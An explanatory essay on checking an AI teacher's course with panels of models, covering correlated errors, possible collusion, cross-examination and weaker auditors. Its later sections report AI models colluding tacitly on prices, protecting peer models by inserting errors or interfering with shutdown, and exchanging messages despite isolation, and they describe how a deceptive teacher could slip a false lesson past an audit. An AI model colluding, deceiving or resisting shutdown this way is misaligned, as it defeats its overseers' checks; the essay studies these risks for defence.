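### A panel that did much better

Liu's main experiment is more favourable to comparing models. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for schools, and Liu compared ways of picking the right solution. Picking the model's most frequent answer was right on 11 problems (36.7 percent). Picking the answer favoured by a panel of models from different developers, each of which had answered the problem once on its own, was right on 17 (56.7 percent). No method could have done better, because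 all twelve solutions to each of the other 13 problems were wrong. Having a model score its own solutions gave only 30.0 percent.

Thirty problems is a small set, but the panel had the same 20-point advantage when a different model wrote the solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its advantage was 2.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Liu's models were no more independent than Kohli's, so independence doesn't explain the difference in results. Models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.47, slightly higher than in Kohli's panel. The correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, so switching models could help, but a panel with a correlation of 0.47 should still be equivalent to only about two independent votes.

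Error correlation doesn't measure whether models that are wrong on the same question give the same wrong answer. Liu treats this separately, as the chance s that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that other mistaken models tend to give. If the models give different answers, the town can see the disagreement and investigate, but it has no such warning when they all give the same wrong answer. The probability that they all do so is the *shared-error floor*, and comparing the models cannot bring the chance of an undetected error below it.

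For M models with average accuracy a and error correlation r, Liu's formula is

floor = s^M × P(all M models are wrong)

where, writing c for 1/r − 1,

P(all M models are wrong) = [(1 − a)c / c] × [((1 − a)c + 1) / (c + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)c + M − 1) / (c + M − 1)]

The product comes from assuming that question difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard way of describing how a probability varies. Each factor is the chance that one more model is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. The factors get larger because each failure is a sign that the question is hard.

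### Three models and a yes-or-no claim

Suppose the town puts a yes-or-no claim to three models, each right 80 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. There is only one wrong answer, so s = 1, and c = 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5. The chance that all three are wrong is

(0.3/1.5) × (1.3/2.5) × (2.3/3.5) = 0.068

The same calculation with 0.8 in place of 0.2 gives the chance that all three are right:

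(1.2/1.5) × (2.2/2.5) × (3.2/3.5) = 0.644

The models therefore agree on about 71 percent of claims, and when they agree, they are wrong 9.6 percent of the time (0.068/0.712). If their errors were independent, that error rate would be 1.5 percent (0.008/0.520).

Suppose the teacher is one of the three models and its course contains 1,000 such claims, 200 of which are wrong. The models disagree on 288 claims, which the town sets aside for testing, and these include 132 of the teacher's errors. The other 68 errors are among the 712 claims on which all three models agreed.

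Finding two-thirds of a teacher's errors without pouring any concrete would be well worth an afternoon's work. The comparison is useful mainly because the town can use it to decide where to look for errors. Taking a majority vote would lose most of this benefit, since under the same assumptions the majority is right only 82.5 percent of the time, barely more often than one model.

All this assumes honest mistakes. Models that were deceiving the town together could agree on whatever they liked.

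### Why open questions do better

Agreement can be stronger evidence when the same three models, just as accurate and just as correlated, answer an open question. If a mistaken model gives the most tempting wrong answer only half the time and otherwise gives one that no other model gives, all three give the same wrong answer in an eighth of the cases where they are all wrong. The floor falls from 0.068 to 0.0085, and unanimous answers are wrong about 1.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than when fully independent models agree on a yes-or-no claim.

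AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that makes an algebra mistake will seldom get the same answer as another model. On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are wrong give the same answer. Even with only three labels in Kohli's experiment, models could be wrong and still disagree. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but they chose the same wrong label on only 29.

| Study | Questions | Form of answer | Models | Unanimous answers that were right |
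|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | AIME 2024 and 2025 | whole number | 4 | 100% |
| Liu | MATH-500, competition mathematics | open | 4 | 99.5% |
| Kohli | sentence pairs | one of three labels | 9 | 90.9% |
| Liu | GPQA, graduate science | multiple choice | 4 | 76.9% |
| Liu | MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | multiple choice | 4 | 70.2% |

The form of the question therefore explains a good part of the difference between the two papers. Another part comes from their baselines, since Kohli compared the panel with its best member and Liu compared it with repeated samples from one model. Liu accepts that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. Both results could easily hold for the same set of models.

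The multiple-choice results in the table are harder to explain by format alone. Wrong answers can differ more across MMLU-Pro's ten options than across the three labels in Kohli's experiment, yet unanimous answers were right far more often in Kohli's experiment. This counts against Liu's suggestion that having ten options forces wrong answers to coincide. The panel got 45.8 percent of questions right on MMLU-Pro and 36.9 percent on GPQA. Those scores are low for models of this generation, so there may be a fault in the set-up or the marking, which would look just like a shared error. The GPQA figure for unanimous answers is also uncertain, because it rests on only about 26 answers, 6 of them wrong.

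Mathematics does not guarantee a low rate of shared errors either. The panel agreed on a wrong answer to 4.0 percent of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, compared with 3.0 percent for GPQA.

Liu found that the shared mistakes on GPQA came from a convention or rule of thumb that every model applied. In one case the models gave a chemical quantity in the unit textbooks normally use, and in another they linked an absorption line in starlight to its most common source. This ought to worry the town, because the usual textbook advice is that gravel should be clean, hard and well graded. Asking an open question doesn't help much if every model has learned the same stock answer.

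Comparing models is even worse at catching omissions. Wrong numbers can differ from model to model, but if several models leave out reactive gravel, their lists of hazards will look reassuringly alike. So the town should ask for long lists and then ask separately about each stage of the work, from the quarry to the finished bridge, to give each model several chances to mention the reaction.

### Some questions are hard for everyone

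Engineers met this problem long before language models. Duplicate hardware protects well against wear, since two pumps will probably fail at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this benefit doesn't necessarily carry over to software, where the faults are in the design. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers nevertheless proposed having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. This scheme, N-version programming, relied on the teams making different mistakes.

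Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

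Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. The group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

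Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The cause of the shared faults is also disputed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code (2026)* lists ambiguous specifications among the reasons for the 1986 result, but Knight and Leveson wrote that none of the common faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others.

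Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make models' errors correlate. Suppose half of the questions are easy and no model gets them wrong, while each model has a 40 percent chance of error on the hard half. Every model is then wrong on 20 percent of questions overall. If all questions were equally difficult, two models would both be wrong on 4 percent of them. Instead, they are both wrong on 16 percent of the hard half, which is 8 percent of all questions, even though they have nothing in common except the questions. In general, the chance that both are wrong is the square of the average error rate plus the variance in the error rate across questions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) credit Eckhardt and Lee with the theoretical case that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently.

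Ron and colleagues also repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. This is a natural mistake, and it made programs by different agents in different languages fail on exactly the same inputs.

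Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. No group had more than 419 failures, so voting limited how bad a group could be, but when two programs in a group had the same fault with circles, the vote preserved it.

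### What else makes models fail alike?

Difficulty isn't the only cause of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

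Exam writers try to make wrong options tempting, so even strangers would agree on wrong answers more often than if they picked at random. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative. Pairs agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or a basic architecture. Accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers and architectures differed.

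Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might find the unusual mistakes first and leave behind those that come naturally to everybody. This may help to explain why better models are more alike. If developers similarly remove their models' odd errors, the models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93 percent of a set of RewardBench comparisons correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

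Adjusting for difficulty made almost no difference to the correlation among the strongest models on these questions. However, Hossain and colleagues judged difficulty by how weaker models did, which may not capture the kind of difficulty that matters for stronger ones. They also say their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Independently trained models may have the same errors and gaps because developers train large models on much of the same public text. If that text is wrong about something or leaves it out, the models probably will be wrong or lack that information too.

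*Distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another, can also pass on mistakes along with skills. This can happen unintentionally when a developer collects web pages that somebody else's model wrote. Removing visible errors from the text may not be enough to prevent it, as the number-sequence result by Cloud and colleagues suggests. How far this happens between models from different developers is a separate question. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the models have no publicly stated connection. This makes a hidden link plausible but doesn't prove one.

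Shared sources also let an outsider mislead all the models at once. Someone who wanted towns to buy a certain quarry's gravel could publish hundreds of pages falsely praising it, and any model trained on those pages might repeat the praise. Asking five models instead of one would then make the falsehood look better supported. The correlation studies above looked at ordinary errors rather than planted ones, so they don't show how often this would work.

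A high correlation between models' errors can result from how error is measured. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Models that always answered 50 percent would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. Even if their forecasts were random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.25, unrelated to one another or to the events, their errors would correlate at about 0.79 when 40 percent of the events happened. A better sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

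### Making the models' errors less alike

Choosing models from different developers is worthwhile, but it reduces shared errors less than one would hope. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. In Liu's experiments, the correlation was 0.52 within a model family and 0.47 across families. Among the frontier models (the most capable ones available) that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench, using different developers made no real difference, with a correlation of 0.40 within a developer and 0.42 across developers.

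Changing the prompt helps even less. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, but the panel still counted as about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.94.

Mixing strong and weak models looks more promising at first. Hossain and colleagues paired frontier models with small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, and found an average error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the panel's effective size on RewardBench, from 1.88 to 3.83 votes.

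But a low correlation doesn't by itself make a model a useful check. On that test, the frontier models were wrong about 11 percent of the time and the small ones about 34 percent. Together with the correlations, these averages imply that when one frontier model is wrong, a frontier model from another developer is right about 52 percent of the time and a small model about 57 percent, which is hardly any better. When the first model is right, the small model wrongly disagrees with it about a third of the time, compared with 6 percent for the other frontier model, so a town using the small model would spend most of its time testing false alarms.

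A small model should be more useful once several frontier models have agreed, because another frontier model would probably repeat their answer. The town could save the small model for claims where a mistake would be expensive, such as which gravel to use for the bridge.

Choosing a panel's models carefully may also help. Li, Yu and Li replaced one or two models in panels of five or seven, which increased the panels' effective size by 25 to 56 percent on a different measure of diversity. Accuracy also rose slightly, even though the models they removed were among the six most accurate and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. But they chose the replacements using items that people had already labelled, so the town would first need questions with trustworthy answers.

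The town could use old exam papers or a few hundred results from the crushing machine to calculate its own panel's error correlation and see which models fail together. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items. The average correlation alone can mislead. Hossain and colleagues show that errors concentrated in a small group of models can lower the measured correlation while making the majority less reliable.

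Like the teacher's track record, such a measurement is evidence only about the type of question it covers. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently. The joint failures would be too rare to observe, just as the town's slow cracks would take too long to appear.

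The remaining option is to consult sources that no AI system has influenced. A textbook printed before language models existed can't have copied an error from one, and nobody can alter every paper copy. A model trained only on text from that period would be similarly protected from distillation, AI-written web pages and recently planted falsehoods. The town would have to be sure of the dates, which is much easier with printed books than with digital files.

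The case for such sources rests on reasoning, since none of the correlation studies above included a model of this kind. Removing AI text also leaves the human errors that the AI learned from. In Spiro's data, the models' forecasts were most biased on largely the same topics as human forecasts made before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure comes from only five topics and may be chance, but it is what we would expect if the models got their biases from people. A pre-AI model and the town's teacher could well have learned the same mistake from the same old book.

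Old records of what happened are safer in this respect than old books of advice. A highway department's repair log may show that bridges built with gravel from one quarry cracked within 15 years, even if the clerk who kept it blamed frost and had never heard of the alkali-silica reaction.

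## Could the models deceive a learner together?

They could, and a town that only counted how many models agreed could not tell. The estimates of a panel's value assumed honest mistakes, but models that aimed to get the town to build with bad gravel could all recommend it. This is *collusion*, in which models support one another's false teaching because they share aims or have an understanding, whether or not they communicate.

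### Three routes to the same lie

The models may communicate with each other and agree on a false story. Running them in separate sessions makes this harder, provided that they have no internet access and no shared files. It would be safer still for the town to run the models on its own machines, because otherwise it has to rely on the hosting company's claim that they are separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages.

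Models can also arrive at the same false story without any contact. Two children who skipped school will probably both tell their teacher they were ill, even if they never agreed on an excuse and are asked separately. If two models each aim to keep the town dependent on AI, and each expects the other to do the same, both may claim that any clean, hard gravel will do. That lie is the obvious choice because it is also the usual textbook advice. Questioning the models separately doesn't prevent this. It helps more to ask questions that have no obvious false answer, such as how much a particular bar of concrete will swell in a wet year, and to choose models that are less likely to share an aim.

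One party may also control all the models. A company or government that controls several developers, or the service the town uses to reach the models, could make every model teach the same thing. This could happen even if the models had no aims of their own and no information about one another. Separating the models and asking them difficult questions would not help much, since the controlling party could supply them all with a complete story. The town would need to find out who owns and runs each model, choose developers with opposed interests, and keep at least one model that it downloaded before anyone had a reason to interfere.

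These precautions don't conflict, so the town can take all of them without knowing which kind of collusion to expect.

### A limit on what agreement can prove

The chance that all the models are backing a false claim limits how confident the town should be, however many of them agree. Let p be the probability the town gives the claim before asking the other models. Let c be the chance that all the other models would back the claim if it were false. To be generous, suppose they would certainly all back it if it were true.

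The claim is then true and backed by everyone with probability p, and false and backed by everyone with probability (1 − p)c. Once the town has seen them all agree, the probability that the claim is true is

p / (p + (1 − p)c)

Real models sometimes reject true claims, so the correct figure will be lower than this limit. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the limit is 0.5/0.525, or about 95 percent. Agreement can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1/c, which is 20 here. To go from even odds to 99.9 percent, the town would need a c of about 0.001.

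Adding models raises the limit only if it lowers c. Suppose the town thinks that, if the claim is false, there is a 5 percent chance that one party controls every model the town can reach and would have them all endorse the claim. Then c is at least 0.05, and the limit is the same for 300 models as for three.

Honest mistakes have the same effect on the formula. In the earlier example, three models are each right 80 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. When the teacher is wrong about a yes-or-no claim, the other two both back it 34 percent of the time without any dishonesty. This is the shared-error floor of 0.068 divided by the teacher's 0.2 error rate. Starting from p = 0.8, the limit is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.34), or about 92 percent. A learner can't tell from agreement alone whether a false claim got through because of a gap in the textbooks or a conspiracy.

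Honest models tend to make the same mistakes where their sources are wrong. But colluding models, like a single deceptive teacher, could choose what to get wrong, so a good record on workability would not show that their value of c for gravel is right.

Joint lies would also come in batches. If the town puts the chance of a conspiracy at 5 percent, it should expect a 95 percent chance of no joint lies in the course and a 5 percent chance of perhaps dozens.

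Nobody can measure the part of c that comes from collusion, so the town has to guess. Even a rough guess is useful because it shows when asking another model is no longer worthwhile. The limit does not apply to outcome tests, which do not depend on the models' honesty.

### Two suspects in separate rooms

Computer scientists have worked out how much a questioner can learn from two powerful liars who can't confer. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes a *verifier* that can do only fairly quick calculations and toss coins, and two *provers* with unlimited computing power that try to convince it that a mathematical statement is true. The provers can plan together for as long as they like beforehand, but once the questioning starts, neither can message the other or see what the other has been asked.

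Ben-Or and colleagues compare this to checking the alibi of two suspects who have carefully prepared a joint story. The interrogator keeps them in separate rooms and asks random questions they could not have foreseen. To count as a proof system, the method must let honest provers convince the verifier of a true statement more than two-thirds of the time. It must also prevent any pair of provers from convincing the verifier of a false statement more than a third of the time. Repeating the process enough times makes both kinds of mistake as rare as needed.

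Babai, Fortnow and Lund give a simple version of the cross-check in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. The second prover hears only that question, so its answer can't depend on the other questions and might as well come from a list that the two provers wrote in advance. When the statement is false, no such list is likely to satisfy the verifier, so the first prover has to depart from it on at least one question to remain convincing.

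With 20 questions, the verifier has at least a 1 in 20 chance each round of picking the place where the answers differ. After 100 rounds, the chance that the provers escape detection every time is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This holds even if the provers talk between rounds, as long as they can't talk during one.

If the two provers can confer during a round, both know every question and can give matching answers, so the verifier might as well be questioning one prover. A single prover can still convince the verifier of any true statement in a class called PSPACE, which covers problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Babai and colleagues showed that two separated provers can do the same for NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the verifier to read. NEXP appears to be much larger than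 PSPACE, although nobody has proved that it is. According to Ben-Or and colleagues, using more than two provers does not extend what the verifier can check, so in this setting keeping two provers separate helps more than adding others.

The town can copy the theorem's procedure without getting its guarantee. In the theorem, the verifier has the statement in front of it, and mathematics ensures that no complete set of answers would pass if the statement is false. But a false account of gravel can be consistent. An engineering course from 1935 that never mentions the alkali-silica reaction need not contradict itself, and two models that had both memorised it would pass any cross-examination. Questioning them separately could therefore miss a well-prepared lie, though it would expose a badly prepared one.

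In the theorem, a mismatch proves cheating because honest provers never make mistakes. The town's models can make mistakes even when they are honest, so two honest models will contradict each other fairly often.

Cross-examination works better when the questions lead to something the town can check for itself. The town could ask one model about the chemistry of the cement, the minerals in the quarry and the expected swelling of a test bar, then ask another model one of these questions, chosen at random. A lie about the gravel would then have to fit the chemist's books, the town's measurements and the other model's answer. Ben-Or and colleagues also mention work by Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz on a verifier that consults several sources, all but one of which may be dishonest. A single reliable source is enough to recover much of what a verifier can learn, which is one reason to include a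 trusted model on the panel.

### Is collusion avoidable?

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people give up on panels of untrusted models too easily. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that collusion among very capable AI systems is not inevitable. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the argument and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. He thinks the conditions that make it easier are mostly unnecessary, and that a sensible designer would want the ones that make it harder anyway.

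| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What the town could do |
|---|---|---|
| only a few models have to join in | many have to join in | ask more models |
| the lie survives a few honest answers | one honest answer spoils it | test any hazard that even one model mentions |
| the models have similar histories and aims | their histories differ or their tasks are opposed | mix developers and have some models look for faults |
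| the models can talk freely | they have few channels | keep sessions separate and offline |
| they deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others did | each answers once and sees nothing | start a fresh session for each question |
| all of them know that these conditions hold | they lack that knowledge | keep quiet about who else is on the panel |

The town tests every hazard that even one model mentions, so all five models in a panel would have to omit the reaction to hide it, whereas three could get their lie through under a majority vote. However, a dishonest model could invent more hazards than the town has time to test.

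As with the class of 20 pupils, using more models helps only if they act independently. If each of 20 models had an independent 20 percent chance of revealing the lie, all 20 would conceal it about 1 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent if they were copies that always behaved alike. For models from different developers, the figure is probably somewhere in between.

Critics reply that such precautions would fail against systems much more intelligent than the people who set them up. They say that if 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, it is hubris to expect people to prevent it. The systems would not need to like each other or want the same things, because each could work out how the others were likely to reason and cooperate if it expected cooperation in return. On this view, only systems with directly opposed aims could be relied on to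 expose one another, and nobody knows how to build those reliably.

This is a strong objection to relying on panels of superintelligent systems, but it is weaker as a claim about all panels. A model that answers one question and remembers nothing afterwards has little information for predicting what the others will do, and lying is risky because another model might tell the truth. Developers could increase that risk by rewarding a model for refusing to join in a deception, or by scoring its answers against those of its peers, as peer prediction does.

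Other objections are more practical. It is hard to keep models from learning about each other because they share so much training text, and many run on the internet, where it is hard to limit what they exchange. Some people accept that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups but expect that two very capable models left to debate each other would collude.

Drexler's argument seems to refute the claim that AI systems would always collude, since a single arrangement in which they wouldn't is enough to do that. But the town needs to know whether its own panel is such an arrangement. Drexler lists precautions but doesn't give a value for c.

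### Keeping prices high without a word

Today's language models can coordinate without talking, at least when they set prices. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Sellers who never discuss prices all keep them high, because each has learned that a price cut would start a price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own, partly to avoid price wars. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how far prices rose. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold two products divided the market among themselves without being told to.

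Most of these experiments gave every seller the same model, so their results apply mainly to copies of one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixtures of different models, using cheap ones from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek families. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and each saw a table of everyone's prices over the last 20 rounds. A seller could earn more in a round by undercutting the others. If all four charged the monopoly price, each earned 0.20 per round, but if one cut its price to 1.50 while the rest kept theirs, it would earn 0.34 and the others 0.08 each.

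When all four sellers used Claude, they still earned 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing sellers. Gemini sellers earned 72 percent of it, and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers earned none of it, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

Mixing the models did not reduce collusion by itself. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models, and markets that included Claude were less so. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The town should therefore use as many developers as it can, and shouldn't assume that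 two are enough.

Some other differences matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started with two patient sellers, both based on the model DeepSeek-R1, which raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two patient models | 22% |
| one patient, one told to care about the short term | 10% |
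| one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| one language model, one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| one larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| three patient models | 36% |
| four patient models | 11% |
| five patient models | 3% |

These results support several of Drexler's conditions. Different aims, less information about the others and a different kind of algorithm all weakened collusion. Even models with the same design failed to keep prices up in groups of five, although three did better than two. A difference in size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Being smaller therefore does not make a model a safe auditor.

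Telling models not to collude may not be enough, though the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. When Keppo and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-5-mini, however, the agents did respond to such instructions.

The sellers in the pricing experiments were in a very different situation from models teaching a lesson about gravel. They shared a goal because they were all instructed to maximise profit, and they could watch each other and retaliate for hundreds of rounds. A model that answers one question in a fresh session can't watch the others or retaliate. The experiments are good evidence that models can reach a shared policy without talking, but only weak evidence about how often they would reach a shared lie. The town could accidentally recreate the sellers' situation if it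 kept one long session open with each model and showed it the others' answers.

### Protecting another model

A model might also give a false answer to protect another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight did so in some cases, for instance by deliberately putting errors in their answers or interfering with a shutdown. The rate was as high as 99 percent in some conditions. It was higher when the other model had been cooperative, but models also protected those they recognised as uncooperative.

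The researchers don't know why this happens. Fortune (2026) quotes them as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also be copying the way people protect one another in the texts they learned from. Whatever the cause, a model the town asks to check a lesson could judge the AI teacher too leniently, even if the two never agreed to cooperate.

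In these staged situations, the model knew that another model was at risk. A model asked only about gravel has no other model to protect, so the town should not say where the lesson came from, and certainly not that the teacher will be switched off if it fails. This won't always work, because a model may recognise another's style or guess why it is being asked.

### Talking themselves into it

Models that discuss a question can agree on a falsehood even if none of them is deceptive. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested this with eight small open models, each grouped only with copies of itself. The claims included common myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Dhayalkar measured how much a model's confidence in a claim changed when it was given a copy's opinion, then used those measurements to simulate groups of 10,000. For four of the eight models,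 the simulated groups usually ended up confident in the false claims.

This happens because small shifts add up. Suppose each round of conversation raises the group's average confidence in a false claim by 2 percentage points. A group that starts at 30 percent will reach 90 percent after 30 rounds, although no single round looks alarming. The group's starting point and the pattern of who talks to whom have little effect on where it ends up.

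Dhayalkar also ran real groups of 12 copies of the same model for eight rounds. The Qwen2.5-7B groups finished with an average confidence of 73 percent in false claims and the Gemma-3-4B groups with 79 percent, but the Llama-3.1-8B groups finished at 14 percent. Size did not explain the difference, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected the false claims and the 7-billion-parameter one accepted them. All the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Those larger models might behave differently, and so might groups that mix models from different developers.

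Adding a few well-informed members to the simulated groups helped little. When 10 percent of members were fixed at 95 percent confidence in the truth, the group's final average moved by at most 15 percentage points. These members mostly stopped the others from agreeing, which would at least give the town a disagreement to investigate.

If the town lets its models debate, it should keep the answer each model gave separately beforehand and compare it with the model's answer afterward. If four out of five models warn about the gravel on their own and none does after an hour of debate, the town should test the gravel.

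## Can a weaker trusted model audit what a stronger one teaches?

A weaker model that the town trusts can find a useful share of the errors in a course, mostly those visible in the text itself, but it could easily miss the worst lesson about gravel. The auditor might be a small model downloaded decades ago and now running on a computer in the town hall. If the other models are lying together, it may be the only honest model on the panel.

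### Why trust the weaker model?

A weaker model is usually trusted because it isn't clever enough to mislead anyone for long. Keeping up a false account of concrete through 1,000 pages, while staying accurate about everything the town will soon see for itself, takes planning that a small model probably can't do. A single misleading answer takes much less planning. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) got deceptive answers from models with as few as 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards. The paper also used a model with 7 billion parameters that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, although nobody had told it to deceive. A weaker model is also easier to fool, and a teacher that knows what the auditor tends to overlook can put its false lesson there.

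The town may also know how the model was trained, especially if the local college did the work, which makes secret instructions and recently planted web pages less of a worry. But nobody can read billions of words of training text, and some biases don't show in any single passage. The model may also lack knowledge it needs. If it was trained only on books printed before 1940, it won't have learned about the alkali-silica reaction, so even if it's honest, it can't warn the town about gravel that causes it.

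A long record is reassuring too, though it covers only the kind of work the model has done. It can also make a useless auditor look good. If 90 percent of a course's claims are true, a model that approves every claim is right 90 percent of the time without catching a single error. The town should therefore ask how many known errors the model caught, not how often it was right.

An old, small, openly trained model is still much safer to trust than the teacher. Its age, size and open training are reasons to think it is honest, but they don't show that it is a good auditor.

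### What can it check in a lesson?

Much of the checking takes less skill than teaching, and a small model can read the whole course in an afternoon.

| Check | What the auditor could catch | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | a lesson credits a rule to a textbook that doesn't contain it | a rule from a real textbook that is wrong |
| Arithmetic | a mix with 350 kg of cement and half that weight of water lists 195 kg of water instead of 175 | correct sums that start from the wrong proportion |
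| Internal consistency | lessons 3 and 40 contradict each other about adding water | a false account that never contradicts itself |
| Conflict with older textbooks | the course has pupils remove the props under a new floor after a day, and the textbooks say to wait much longer | anything that engineers discovered after the textbooks came out |
| Missing steps | the instructions never tell pupils to keep new concrete damp | a step that no text known to the auditor mentions |

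How well the auditor would check the lesson on gravel depends on what it was trained on. If the course leaves out reactive gravel and the auditor was trained on modern engineering texts, it could well notice the omission. That takes knowledge of the relevant texts more than intelligence, which is probably the best argument for using a small model at all.

A deceptive teacher that expects an audit would instead include a lesson on the reaction, describe the chemistry correctly and recommend a genuine test that the town's gravel will pass. The gravel will pass because early tests can miss slow cracking. The auditor would find that the lesson covers the topic, cites a real source and gets the sums right. But it cannot examine the gravel, tell whether a wet mix looks right to someone experienced, or tell whether a slowly cracking bridge will pass under the inspection rules.

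### How many errors do AI reviewers find?

In the most relevant experiment, two AI reviews together found little more than half of the errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of work (programs, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and plant five errors in each. Models then reviewed the pieces in 900 sessions under ten set-ups.

When Claude reviewed its own work twice, each time in a fresh session without the conversation that had produced it, it found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7 percent). One such review combined with one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, found 85 (56.7 percent). Claude found 56 of these and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both models missed the remaining 65 errors.

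GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's design can't separate the two explanations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, is the closest match to the town's auditor, and it had no advantage over same-model review. It found 20 to 24 percent of the errors in one session, while Claude found 27 percent and GPT-5.4 found 38 to 40 percent. Its complaints matched a planted error slightly more often than Claude's or GPT-5.4's did, so it didn't waste more of the reader's time per complaint.

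All the reviewers were worse at noticing omissions than factual errors. Flash caught 35 percent of factual errors but only 17 percent of missing functions, and GPT-5.4 caught 58 and 21 percent. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they suggest that a missing lesson on gravel would be harder to catch than a wrong figure for cement.

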